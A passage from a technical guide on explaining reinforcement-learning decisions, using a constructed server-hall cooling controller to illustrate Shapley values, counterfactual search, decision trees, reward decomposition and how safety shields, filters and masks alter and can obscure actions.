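The final pair of numbers also leaves out information that is in the table, because different margins can give the same contributions. Suppose the margins had been 0 with neither reading, +5 with temperature alone, +1 with load alone and +1 with both. The contributions would again be +2.5 and −1.5, but the load alone would have favoured "lower", whereas in the constructed example it favours "hold". An investigator who wants to know whether the temperature changed the decision needs all four margins, so they are worth storing if there are few enough readings.

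### An action, its outcome or a prediction

A Shapley value is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which result it divides up. Beechey and colleagues distinguish between explaining an agent's action, the outcome of that action and a prediction of the outcome. In their example, a vehicle navigates by road signs that each show a direction and a distance. It loses 1 point for every move and earns 10 for arriving. At the first junction the sign points right, but the route to the left is equally short. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map.

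| What to explain | Result for the direction sign at the first junction | Question about the constructed controller |
|---|---|---|
| Action | +0.25 to the probability of turning right | Which readings made the policy more likely to propose "lower"? |
| Outcome | 0 | How much did having each reading at 14:00 improve the reward collected? |
| Prediction | −0.25 to the predicted reward | Which readings raised or reduced the estimate of future reward? |

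The sign influences the action because the vehicle follows it, but it doesn't affect the outcome because both routes are equally long. The sign also affects the predicted score. The vehicle can expect 8 points from the first junction and 9 from the second, so someone who doesn't know which junction it has reached would predict 8.5. The sign at the first junction shows that the vehicle still has further to go, which lowers the prediction to 8. Direction and distance each account for half of this 0.5-point reduction, because either one is enough to identify the junction.

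Confusing an explanation of an agent's prediction with an explanation of its outcome can lead to the wrong conclusion. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) illustrates this with noughts and crosses. An agent faces a perfect opponent that has two marks in a row, and it must block the line or lose, so the opponent's two marks clearly matter. But a perfect agent always draws, so the predicted result is the same in every position, and the Shapley values for the prediction are zero for all nine squares. The Shapley values for the outcome give most credit to the opponent's two marks. Some earlier studies had applied Shapley values to an agent's predictions to explain the agent, without examining what the resulting numbers meant.

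This warning applies to the margin in the constructed example because that margin comes from action values, which are predictions. A controller that picks the highest action value prefers "lower" to "hold" whenever the full margin is positive, so the +1 is closely tied to the choice. However, the margins of +3 and −1 are averages over other situations and don't establish what the controller would do if it really lost a sensor. An explanation of the action itself would use the probability of proposing "lower", not the margin.

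An outcome explanation takes more work. In the 2025 version of the method, the agent acts on incomplete readings only in the state being examined and on full readings everywhere else, and the analyst calculates the total reward it would collect. For the server hall, this simulation would have to include the shield, which blocked "lower". Otherwise, the analysis could credit the temperature reading with an energy saving that never happened.

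### Correlated readings and impossible states

To calculate the margin with only the temperature known, the analyst has to fill in values for the load. The analyst can draw loads at random from the whole history of the hall, whatever the temperature was at the time. This is simple, but it can combine readings that never occur together, such as the load of the busiest afternoon with the inlet temperature of a shutdown. The network was never trained on such a state, so its output may be arbitrary. According to Beechey and colleagues, the widely used package SHAP treated inputs as independent in this way, and earlier reinforcement learning studies that used it made the same assumption, mostly implicitly.

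The other option is to draw only loads that occurred when the inlet was at about 25.4 °C. This avoids impossible states but can give credit to a reading that the policy doesn't use. Suppose the controller receives the outdoor temperature but its policy ignores it. On hot days the inlet air is also warmer, so the outdoor temperature helps to predict what the policy will do, and the method gives it some of the credit.

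Beechey and colleagues prefer the second approach. They argue that neural networks use nearly every input to some degree, so truly irrelevant readings are rare, and that nobody can interpret a policy's response to an impossible state. This is a good argument for a general account of the decision. It is weaker when an investigator wants to know whether one faulty sensor affected the proposal, because credit that only reflects correlation could implicate the wrong sensor. If the correct reading is available from another source, the investigator can rerun the policy with it instead of using attribution. Either way, the analyst should record how they filled in the unknown readings, because that choice can change the Shapley values for the same decision.

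Even correctly calculated values don't reveal the network's reasoning or the causes of events in the hall, as Beechey and colleagues stress. In their 2023 paper, they accidentally swapped the contributions of two coordinates in a taxi-driving task and still wrote an interpretation of them, which they later corrected. A reader can find a sensible explanation for wrong numbers, as Atrey and colleagues found with saliency maps.

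The amount of computation is another obstacle. With n readings there are 2ⁿ combinations, so two readings need four calculations, but the 38 inputs of the bike-sharing simulator would need about 275 billion. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the Shapley values instead. On a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight inputs, the mean squared error against exact values fell below 0.01. Training also gave stable results on a version with 36 inputs, but nobody can calculate the exact values there, so the accuracy of the estimates is unknown. Errors could rise sharply when the policy changed faster than the explanation networks. Beechey and Şimşek have not yet tested whether the explanations help people.

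A team that uses such estimates for the constructed controller should therefore first compare them with exact values on a reduced set of readings. An error of 0.1 in a contribution would hardly matter at 14:00, when the margin was +1, but it could reverse the sign in a closer decision.

### What would have had to be different

For the 14:00 proposal, a counterfactual state might have a warmer inlet, which would have led the policy to propose "hold". Some people find a concrete alternative like this easier to understand than a list of contributions. With only two readings, a developer can find a counterfactual by raising the temperature in small steps until the proposal changes. A search over dozens of linked readings needs a way to exclude combinations that could not occur.

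Gajcin and colleagues built EARL, a software library that offers four search methods. GANterfactual-RL is trained on a large set of recorded states. One neural network, the generator, alters a state so that it resembles those in which the policy takes a different action, while a second network is trained to distinguish generated states from real ones. The method doesn't account for how one state leads to the next.

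RACCER searches for states that the system could reach by a sequence of actions. It prefers short sequences that the policy would be likely to follow and that reliably lead to the new state, even if the environment is partly random. The original version searches a tree of possible actions. RACCER-Advance uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate sequences, to search for future changes that could produce a different decision. RACCER-Rewind uses the same technique to search for earlier actions that would have led to a different decision now.

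Gajcin and colleagues tested the methods on CitiBikes, a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme. Their version had five stations, and the policy chose how many bikes to move between them. The penalty was 100 points for each missing bike and 0.01 for each bike moved. The researchers selected the 100 states, out of 306, in which the choice of action mattered most.

| Method | Coverage | Plausible states | Time per explanation |
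|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 99% | 82% | Under 1 millisecond, after about 16 hours of training |
| RACCER | 99% | 100% | 191 seconds |
| RACCER-Advance | 99% | 100% | 35 seconds |
| RACCER-Rewind | 99% | 100% | 71 seconds |

Coverage is the share of the 100 states for which the method found a counterfactual. A counterfactual counted as plausible if it passed three checks, such as that no station held more bikes than it had room for. The RACCER methods take their states from the simulator, so their perfect plausibility score largely results from their design. Nearly one in five of GANterfactual-RL's states failed even these modest checks, and an operator given one as an explanation could waste time on a situation that cannot arise.

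The similarity results are less impressive, as the original RACCER changed about 31% of the inputs on average (12 out of 38) and GANterfactual-RL changed about 69%. An explanation that depends on twelve changed readings is hardly simple. The test also accepted any change of action, so it did not address why the policy chose "lower" rather than "hold". Gajcin and colleagues name the lack of a user study as a limitation.

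An operator with seconds to act can't wait 35 seconds for an explanation, but an investigator could easily wait three minutes. RACCER also needs an environment it can reset to an earlier state. Nobody can reset a real server hall, so its owner would need a good simulator. And because RACCER reaches its alternatives through the system's own actions, it isn't suited to showing what the policy would have proposed if a broken sensor had been working. Rerunning the policy with the corrected reading shows that more directly.

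### Using a policy that people can read

All of these methods try to infer how evidence influenced the decision of a network that nobody can read. The alternative is to use a readable policy, such as a decision tree. Each branch compares a reading with a limit, and the path ends at an action. The path for a given decision shows which readings the policy used, which it didn't, and which limits it applied. Explaining a decision this way doesn't require inventing values for unknown readings.

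Milani and colleagues describe two ways to obtain such a tree. CUSTARD adds tree-building steps to the actions available during training, so the agent learns a tree directly, although neural networks still assist with the learning. VIPER trains a tree to copy the choices of a finished network. It concentrates on states in which the worst action would be much worse than following the policy, so that the tree is most accurate where mistakes would do the most harm.

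A decision tree extracted from a network only approximates the network's policy while the network still chooses the actions. If the tree is used to choose them instead, its path shows exactly how each action was chosen, but the owner must accept the tree's mistakes.

Trees have other drawbacks. Milani and colleagues mention a type of trainable tree that loses performance when its developers convert it into ordinary yes-or-no branches. Each branch normally tests one reading against a fixed limit, so some simple rules are awkward to express. "Lower the cooling if the inlet is cool for the present load" depends on the relationship between two readings, which a tree can only approximate with a series of steps. Adding steps improves the approximation but makes the tree harder to read. Policies built from formulas can express such relationships, but learning to read them takes more effort.

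*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes readable policies as especially valuable in fields such as healthcare and autonomous driving, where people need to understand the agent's reasoning. Whether the loss in performance is acceptable depends on the installation. The owner can measure that loss by running a tree and a network through the same simulated year and comparing energy use, overheating and wear. For a controller with a handful of numerical readings and three actions, a tree is worth trying before Shapley values or counterfactual searches. A tree is much less realistic for a policy that works from camera images, because a single pixel means almost nothing.

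The evidence log is still necessary even when the policy is readable. If the software had been repeating a reading from 13:40, the path through the decision tree at 14:00 would be accurate, but the temperature it used would be twenty minutes old.

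## Splitting the value of an action into reward components

Reward decomposition splits each action value into one part per component of the reward. This shows the predicted gains and losses behind a proposal, which can't be learned from the readings that influenced it. In the constructed example, the action value of "lower" was 1 point higher than that of "hold". The difference could reflect a small energy saving with no drawbacks, or a large saving that barely outweighs a warmer hall and more wear. Decomposition distinguishes these cases, which matters because a manager might accept the first and object to the second.

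### Why the parts add up

The constructed controller's reward at each step is the sum of three penalties:

r = r(energy) + r(temperature) + r(wear)

Every future reward that counts towards an action value is itself a sum of three penalties, so the terms can go in any order, with all the energy penalties first, then the temperature penalties, then those for wear. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, which gives:

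Q(s, a) = E[ Σₖ γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ ] = Σ꜀ E[ Σₖ γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ(c) ] = Σ꜀ Q꜀(s, a)

Here c is a component and k counts the steps from now. The component value Q꜀ is the same expected total for one penalty alone. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives this proof for a policy that picks actions at random, but the same steps work for any fixed policy.

The proof requires every component value to use the same policy and the same discount factor. It doesn't require the components to be independent, and energy and temperature clearly aren't. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) adds that each component can be a complicated function of the state, as long as the reward is the sum of the components. If a developer had multiplied the electricity price by the amount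 of overheating, nobody could divide the product fairly between energy and temperature, but it could be a separate component.

The component values at 14:00 in the constructed example are:

| Action | Energy | Temperature | Wear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | −20 | −9 | −3 | −32 |
| Hold | −26 | −6 | −1 | −33 |
| Raise | −34 | −2 | −3 | −39 |

Every number is negative because every component is a penalty. The policy proposes "lower" because −32 is the highest total.

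### From faster learning to explanation

Researchers first split rewards to design and train agents. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent from simpler subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. Each subagent sends its action values to a central arbitrator, which adds them up and picks the action with the highest sum.

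Van Seijen and colleagues split the reward into components to speed up learning. A component often depends on only a few of the inputs, which makes its value easier for a network to learn. In one test, an agent had to collect five fruits on a grid with ten possible fruit locations, and each location had its own component. The agent did clearly better than a standard one with an identical network. A larger version of the method scored above human level at the video game Ms. Pac-Man.

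*Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) used the split to explain decisions in programs where the programmer leaves some choices open and reinforcement learning fills them in. The programmer labels each reward with a type, and the program learns a separate action value for each type. Without the labels, the only explanation for a choice is that its total value was higher.

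A year later, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues found in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* that some methods designed for faster learning produce component values that are wrong as explanations. Their corrected method and two forms of explanation are still in use, and *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) presents them as the main tools for this purpose. Saulières counts ten works that explain an action by its expected rewards and 16 that explain it by the states it is expected to lead to.

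### When each component plans alone

Q-learning, a common way to learn action values, updates its estimate for an action using the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. When the reward has several components, each may have a different best next action. In one version of van Seijen and colleagues' method, each component's update uses the action that is best for that component. The energy value is then calculated as if the controller will save energy from the next step onwards, and the temperature value as if it will keep the hall cool. The controller cannot do both, so the total is too high. Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting policy is generally not the best one, and accept this in exchange for faster learning.

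The error can stop a system from acting at all. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that can stay where it is or go to one of two goals, either of which ends the task. Suppose each goal is worth 1 point and the discount factor is 0.9. Going straight to a goal earns 1 point. Each goal's component values waiting one step at 0.9, because it is calculated as if the agent will go to that goal next. Adding the two components gives waiting an apparent value of 1.8, so the agent waits forever. This would also happen if the goals were worth 1 and 1.2 points, so the problem doesn't depend on a tie.

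Juozapaitis and colleagues found the same behaviour in Cliffworld, a small grid with gold, treasure, a monster and cliffs. An agent whose components planned separately stopped directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. The gold component predicted that the agent could still collect the gold, which was impossible after taking the treasure because that ended the game. A chart of this agent's component values would show gold as a reason for its actions, although the agent never went to collect any. In Lunar Lander, a simulation of a spacecraft landing, the same kind of agent learned to crash, which ended the penalties for fuel and speed.

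Juozapaitis and colleagues' method, decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ), fixes this by finding the next action with the highest total value and using it to update every component. They prove that the total and all the component values converge to the correct values if they are stored in a table and the usual conditions for Q-learning hold. With neural networks, the evidence is experimental. In Cliffworld, where they could calculate the exact values, drQ's error fell to nearly zero, while the error of the separately planned components remained large.

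Russell and Zimdars had already found a way to keep the components consistent by using Sarsa, an algorithm that updates each value using the action the agent actually takes next. However, Sarsa's values include the consequences of random actions the agent sometimes tries while learning, which is a drawback for explanation. If the constructed controller explored during training but not in service, its temperature values could include overheating from random actions that it no longer takes.

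Checking that the components add up to the total is therefore not enough. Van Seijen and colleagues also trained components on the assumption that all later actions would be random. Those values add up exactly, but they don't describe the policy in use. A buyer should ask the supplier which policy the component values assume, and whether that includes the shield. If the shield keeps blocking "lower" all afternoon, values that ignore it will overstate the energy saving.

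Another simple check is whether each component's value has a sign that is possible for that component. In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues saw large positive values for components that could only be penalties. They traced the error to the training software, which had produced small positive values early on and then amplified them. A positive energy value in the constructed example would also be an error, but the total might still look normal.

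### Comparing two actions

A reward difference explanation subtracts the component values of one action from those of another. For actions a and b in state s, the difference for component c is:

Δ꜀(s, a, b) = Q꜀(s, a) − Q꜀(s, b)

To compare actions a and b, subtract each reward component's value for b from its value for a. A positive difference is a reason for a, and a negative one is a reason for b. This comparison suits contrastive questions, such as why the policy chose a rather than b, because b is the foil.

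| Comparison at 14:00 | Energy | Temperature | Wear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lower" rather than "hold" | +6 | −3 | −2 | +1 |
| "Lower" rather than "raise" | +14 | −7 | 0 | +7 |
| "Hold" rather than "raise" | +8 | −4 | +2 | +6 |

The policy ranked "lower" above "hold" because the expected energy advantage of 6 points outweighed the expected disadvantages of 3 points for temperature and 2 for wear. Wear counts against "lower" when the alternative is "hold" but makes no difference when the alternative is "raise", so a statement about the role of wear is incomplete unless it names the alternative.

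The Shapley values divided this same margin of +1 between the readings, with temperature contributing +2.5. Here temperature contributes −3. The two figures don't conflict, because the first is for the temperature reading and the second is for the temperature penalty. A cool inlet made "lower" more attractive, but lowering the cooling would still warm the hall. The label "temperature" could refer to either contribution, so explanations should use distinct labels such as "inlet reading" and "overheating penalty".

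The margin is also small compared with the errors a trained network might make. It depends on six estimated values, three for each action. If each could be wrong by 0.2 points, the margin could be wrong by 1.2 points, enough to reverse the ranking of the two actions. The explanation would still describe the policy's choice accurately, since the policy uses the same estimates, but it would not establish that "lower" was actually the better action.

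### The fewest reasons that are enough

With a dozen components, a full list of differences is too long for an operator. Erwig and colleagues therefore defined a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Someone can find it as follows:

1. Add up the sizes of all the disadvantages.
2. Take the largest advantage, then the next largest, and so on.
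3. Stop as soon as their sum is greater than the sum of the disadvantages.

When "lower" is compared with "hold", the disadvantages total 5 and the energy advantage is 6, so energy alone is sufficient. If an action is at least as good in every component, it has no disadvantages to outweigh and the set is empty.

Juozapaitis and colleagues add a second set, which contains the disadvantages that make every advantage in the first set necessary. It is the smallest group of disadvantages whose total exceeds the sum of the first set without its smallest advantage. Suppose an action has advantages of 4 and 3 and disadvantages of 5 and 1. Both advantages are necessary, because 7 exceeds 6 but 4 does not. The disadvantage of 5 exceeds the 4 that remains without the smaller advantage, so it is enough to explain why the action needed both advantages.

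For the 14:00 proposal, leaving out energy leaves nothing to outweigh, so any single disadvantage would do. The rule is to use the largest, which is temperature. The compact explanation is "lower, because it saves energy, even though it makes the hall warmer". The second half is worth including on an operator's screen because a reader could easily take "energy alone is sufficient" to mean that the temperature didn't matter, when it means only that energy outweighs everything else.

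How much shorter these explanations are depends on the task. Erwig and colleagues tested them on an agent that collects fruit while lightning strikes at random, with nine reward types. Explaining why the agent moved right rather than up took three fruits, worth 0.22 together, to outweigh disadvantages of 0.20. One fruit was enough to explain why it moved right rather than left. Across all pairs of actions, one reward type was enough in the vast majority of cases. However, this is a single artificial task, and most of its reward types are fruits in different places. Explaining a controller with many components of similar size could require most of them.

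Omar Khan and colleagues gave an earlier, stricter definition in 2009. As Erwig and colleagues describe it, the reasons had to prove that the chosen action was better than every alternative. This often takes more reasons, because an action may beat one alternative on cost and another on safety. Comparing just two actions gives a shorter explanation, which is enough to answer someone who asks why the policy didn't choose "hold".

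### Values relative to the worst action

A chart of the absolute component values can be hard to read. The energy bars, at −20, −26 and −34, take up most of the space, although much of that penalty is unavoidable. Feit and colleagues propose relative values, calculated by subtracting each component's value for its worst action. The worst energy value is −34, for "raise", so the relative energy value of "lower" is −20 − (−34) = 14.

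| Action | Energy | Temperature | Wear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Hold | 8 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Raise | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

No relative value is negative, and the difference between any two actions stays the same. "Lower" still beats "hold" by 1 point and "raise" by 7. The table also shows that "lower" is best for energy, "raise" for temperature, and "hold" for wear.

Converting absolute values to relative ones loses information, so Feit and colleagues show developers both in their dashboard. If the absolute temperature values had been −109, −106 and −102 instead of −9, −6 and −2, the relative values would be the same. But the first set would mean that the controller predicts serious overheating whichever action it takes, which an operator urgently needs to know. Relative values also depend on which actions are listed. Adding "switch off", with a very bad temperature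 value, would raise the temperature bars for the other three actions without changing the choice between them.

MacGlashan and colleagues use a related measure, called influence, which indicates how far the preferred action would move if one component were missing. A component can have a large value but little influence because its value is nearly the same for every action, or because another component outweighs it. For continuous actions such as pump speeds, influence is the distance between the best action with the component and the best action without it. They approximate this distance by comparing the directions in which training would push the policy.

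For the constructed controller, it is enough to delete one column at a time and see which action wins. Without energy, the totals are −12, −7 and −5, so the policy would propose "raise". Without temperature or without wear, it would still propose "lower". By this measure only energy had any influence at 14:00, which would mislead an operator who is worried about the temperature. The temperature penalty already counted against "lower", so removing it only makes "lower" win more easily. Changing the weights shows how close that penalty came to reversing the choice.

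### How much the weights would have to change

Developers usually multiply each component by a weight that sets its importance. MacGlashan and colleagues show that the proof still holds with these weights, so the total value is the weighted sum of the component values. Developers can then change a weight and recalculate the total without learning the component values again.

If the energy weight is multiplied by w, "lower" beats "hold" at 14:00 when 6w − 3 − 2 > 0, that is, when w > 5/6. Cutting the energy weight by more than a sixth would therefore reverse the choice.

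| Energy weight, as a share of its present value | Action with the highest total |
|---|---|
| More than 5/6 | Lower |
| Between 1/4 and 5/6 | Hold |
| Less than 1/4 | Raise |

The same calculation for the other components shows that "hold" would score higher than "lower" if the temperature weight rose by more than a third or the wear weight by more than half. These figures are more useful to a manager than the margin of +1. If the owner guessed the energy weight and could just as well have chosen one 20% lower, the preference for "lower" is weakly supported.

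The calculation keeps the component values fixed, so it assumes that the controller uses the new weight for one decision and then returns to its old policy. A controller retrained with the new weight would also act differently afterwards, which would change the component values. The 5/6 threshold is accurate for the 14:00 choice but doesn't predict how a retrained policy would run the hall.

Planning researchers study the larger change by letting the system replan for every set of weights. In *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems*, Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues (2023) describe a robot with two routes to its goal. One is shorter and carries less risk of a collision, but passes through private and semi-private rooms, which the other avoids. The researchers score each route from 0 to 1 on each quality, where 0 is the worse of the two routes'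 results.

| Route | Travel time | Collision risk | Privacy | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through private rooms | 0.147 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.215 |
| Around them | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |

When travel time, collisions and privacy have equal weight, the planner sends the robot around the rooms, although the route through them is better on travel time and collisions. It sends the robot through the rooms if only travel time counts, or if travel time and collisions count equally and privacy is ignored.

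Equal weights favoured privacy partly because of how the researchers scaled the scores. The shorter route saves about 15% of the travel time and so scores only 0.147, while the difference in privacy covers the whole range from 0 to 1. A weight therefore means little without the scale of the component it multiplies. Two controllers that give energy and temperature equal weight could behave very differently if one counts energy in kilowatt-hours and the other in euros.

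A real system has too many possible plans to compare in a table. Wohlrab and colleagues run the planner with many combinations of weights and summarise the results statistically, which they demonstrate on two systems. One technique finds the combinations of qualities that account for most of the variation between plans, another groups similar plans, and a decision tree shows which weights or choices lead to each group. The method helps an owner choose weights before the system runs, whereas the component values explain a decision the system has already made. The method also requires a model of the environment that a planner can use, and online learning is often used because no such model is available.

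### Policies without action values

Feit and colleagues limit their method to value-based learning. Many controllers instead use actor-critic methods, in which one network, the actor, chooses the action and a second, the critic, estimates action values to train the actor. MacGlashan and colleagues give the critic one output per reward component, train each output on its own part of the reward, and add the outputs when they update the actor.

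They tried this with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for continuous actions, in eight simulated environments. A simple version did significantly worse than ordinary SAC. After they changed how the critic combines its estimates and how it resolves conflicts between the components during training, the method performed slightly better than SAC on average. SAC gives the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably, which encourages exploration, and this bonus becomes a component too. The bonus doesn't measure anything in the server hall, but without it the component values wouldn't add up to the total.

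These component values come from the critic, but the actor selects the action. If training has not made the two agree, the critic may rate "hold" highest while the actor proposes "lower". A chart of the critic's values would then support "hold" instead of explaining the proposed action. The tool should check whether the proposed action has the highest total and display a warning if it does not.

Other policy-based methods estimate advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than the policy's average in that state. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) describes an architecture that learns one advantage function for each reward component, including for PPO, a popular algorithm of this type. But PPO normally estimates advantages only for actions the system took, so explaining why it rejected an alternative requires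 a simulator or an additional model.

In Milani and colleagues' account, the designer splits the reward before training starts. An owner who has already trained a controller on the total reward can still run the finished policy in a simulator, once for each action, and record the penalties separately. This gives component values for the existing policy, but they depend on the simulator.

### When the parts have no useful names

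The proof doesn't require the components to mean anything to a person. Van Seijen and colleagues note that there are infinitely many ways to split a reward, and they choose one that is easy to learn. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an algorithm that splits the reward into positive and negative parts because it takes logarithms, which aren't defined for negative numbers. That split would put all three of the constructed controller's penalties in the same component, so it wouldn't help explain the controller's choices.

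Software can also search for a split. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes one approach that looks for parts an agent can obtain, and can obtain independently of each other. Those are reasonable conditions for learning, but neither ensures that the parts correspond to anything a reader would recognise. An explanation such as "component 2 favoured lowering the cooling" is no use to a manager until someone has found out what component 2 measures, named it and tested whether the name fits.

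Even named components can be misleading when some are shaping rewards, which developers add to guide learning towards the real goal. In Lunar Lander, the real rewards and penalties are for landing safely, crashing and using fuel, while the shaping rewards are for staying upright, slowing down and approaching the landing pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues were surprised to find that the shaping rewards almost entirely determined the decisions of their well-trained agents. Near the ground, where they expected the risk of a crash to matter most, the sufficient reasons were speed and distance from the pad.

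Potential-based shaping should have no effect on the comparison. Van Seijen and colleagues mention that it leaves the best policy unchanged. It assigns a number, the potential, to each state. The reward at each step is the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one. Over a long run the intermediate potentials cancel out, leaving only minus the potential of the starting state. That is the same for every action, so the difference between any two actions is zero. If the bar for this type of shaping isn't close to zero in a reward difference explanation, the software or the learned values contain an error. Shaping rewards of any type should at least have their own label, so that readers don't mistake a training aid for one of the owner's goals.

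Some rewards have no separate parts. Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, and it gives each new response a single score. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) explains a high score by pointing to similar examples in the training data. Even the nearest example can be quite different from the response. A weighted mixture may match the response more closely, but several mixtures can match equally well, so the explanation isn't unique. If the hall's operators had trained the cooling controller by choosing between temperature charts, it might well have learned to avoid waste and overheating, but its reward would have no energy component to show.

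### Asking a language model to split the reward

Many reward functions do contain meaningful parts, but the code returns only their total. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) use language models to separate them. Their system answers questions about a trained policy with five language-model agents, each with its own task. When a question calls for reward components, it works as follows:

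1. The coordinator interprets the question and selects a method.
2. The coder reads the reward function, identifies its parts and rewrites the code so that it returns each part separately.
3. The system runs the new code. If it fails, the debugger analyses the error and the coder tries again.
4. Once the code runs, the evaluator checks whether it does what the user asked for, and sends it back if not.
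5. A simulator follows the policy into the future and records each part over time, and the explainer describes the result in words.

The record over time is a useful addition because a temperature value of −9 doesn't show whether the hall would overheat in ten minutes or drift slightly above its target for hours. An operator would respond differently to each. However, the simulator follows only the most probable course of events, whereas an action value is an average over possible outcomes. A 5% chance of a 100-point penalty lowers that average by 5 points but would not appear in the simulation.

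Kim and colleagues tested the system on a standard control problem, in which a SAC policy adjusts two pumps to keep the water in two tanks at set levels. Using the language model GPT-4.1 and a few examples in its instructions, the coordinator assigned 97.5% of 90 questions to the correct type. The researchers also measured how often the system produced working code for alternative control policies, and found that the debugger reduced failures. They did not score the reward splitting in the same way, but illustrated it with one case, in which the policy first corrected the level in the second tank and then both levels together. The reward in this problem is easy to split because it is already a plain sum of two level errors and a penalty for abrupt changes.

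A developer can check such a split without relying on another language model. For each recorded step, the new parts should add up to the reward that the original code returned. This would catch a missing or duplicated penalty, but not swapped labels, because swapping the energy and wear labels doesn't change the sum. To check the labels, the developer can change one quantity at a time in the simulator. For example, doubling only the electricity used should change only the energy part.

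### Correct components and the wrong goal

A component value shows what the policy was optimising, which developers chose. The temperature value of −9 is a forecast of the penalty they wrote into the reward function. If that penalty relied on only a few inlet sensors, it would be a poor measure of the danger to the servers. In that case, the energy, temperature and wear values would explain the proposal faithfully, but the proposal could still be bad.

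The shield's block at 14:00 raises this question, because the policy rated "lower" only 3 points worse than "hold" on temperature, but the safety rule prohibited it. The penalty for heat may be too small, or the rule may be stricter than the equipment needs. No calculation with the component values can decide between these explanations, since the values all come from the reward function in doubt. The owner would need other evidence, such as the manufacturer's temperature limits and the hall's record of server failures.

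If the penalty turns out to be too small, a developer can start by adjusting the weights. Raising the temperature weight by more than a third would have made the policy itself choose "hold" at 14:00. If the weight is right but the forecast is wrong, the fault is in what the policy learned. Milani and colleagues suggest tracing which training experiences shaped each component's estimate, ideally to identify those that a developer should remove. For the cooling controller, this might show that the temperature component's estimates came mostly from data collected in winter, when lowering the cooling was nearly harmless.

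## Reporting when a safety mechanism changed the action

At 14:00 the constructed controller held the cooling steady, although its policy gave "lower" a higher value. For each action, the shield estimates the risk that the inlet air will pass 27 °C within the next 30 minutes. It blocks any action whose risk exceeds 0.05.

| Action | Action value | Estimated risk | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | −32 | 0.08 | No |
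| Hold | −33 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Raise | −39 | 0.01 | Yes |

The controller executed the permitted action with the highest action value, which was "hold".

A chart of reward components cannot explain why the controller held the cooling, because the policy rated "hold" 1 point worse than "lower". The policy predicted that "hold" would keep the hall cooler and reduce wear, but neither benefit was the reason for holding. The components are useful only after "lower" is ruled out, when they explain why the controller held the cooling rather than raising it.

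### Four ways to change an action

A shield can remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses. The review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls this pre-shielding. The software can do this with a mask, a list of forbidden actions that versions of some popular learning algorithms, including PPO, accept as an extra input.

In post-shielding, the policy chooses an action first and the shield replaces it if it is unsafe, as in the constructed example. The replacement depends on the design. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), the policy submits a ranked list of actions and the shield executes the first safe one. Without a ranking, the shield uses an arbitrary but fixed safe action. The constructed controller ranks its actions by value, so the ranking explains why it held instead of raising the cooling. With a fixed replacement,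 the only reason might be that "hold" was safe, in which case any further reason given in an explanation would be made up.

For continuous actions such as a fan speed, a safety filter can change the number slightly instead of rejecting it. A common design executes the safe value closest to the proposed one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes three main types of safety filter. Some simulate the system ahead of time to check each action. Others gradually slow the system as it approaches the edge of a known safe region. A third type calculates the largest safe region in advance and keeps the system from leaving it.

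Suppose a version of the constructed controller set a fan speed, and the policy proposed 60% but the filter executed 64%. This change doesn't look like a block, and if the log recorded only executed speeds, 64% would appear to be the policy's choice. The log should therefore store both speeds. A filter that acts gradually may make small corrections all day, so instead of flagging every difference, the owner can decide how large a change has to be before anyone is told about it.

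The most drastic option is a switch to a backup controller, usually a simpler one that engineers have checked thoroughly. A monitor hands over control while the backup can still keep the system safe, and the backup may stay in control for minutes or hours. During that time, the policy may keep proposing actions that the system doesn't carry out. *xSRL*, a 2025 conference paper by Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, describes a milder version in which a separate safety policy takes over only for single actions whose estimated risk is too high.

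After a switch to the backup, the reason for an action can be a much earlier reading. If the backup took over at 13:20 and was still running at 14:00, the 14:00 readings might look entirely normal. The explanation has to include the reading that triggered the switch and the condition for handing control back.

| Mechanism | What a log of executed actions shows | What reveals the intervention |
|---|---|---|
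| Mask | An apparently free choice | The permitted actions, and the policy's choice without the mask |
| Replacement | The substitute action | The proposed action and the replacement rule |
| Filter | A slightly different number | The proposed number |
| Backup controller | A series of actions from another controller | Which controller was in charge, the trigger, and the times of the switch and return |

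### Why a mask hides interventions

Suppose a version of the constructed policy chose at random, with probabilities of 60% for "lower", 30% for "hold" and 10% for "raise". If a mask removes "lower", the software rescales the other two to 75% and 25%. Someone who reads only the final probabilities will see a strong preference for "hold", which the unrestricted policy would have chosen half as often as "lower". A count of blocked proposals would also be zero, even if the mask had removed the policy's most probable action all afternoon.

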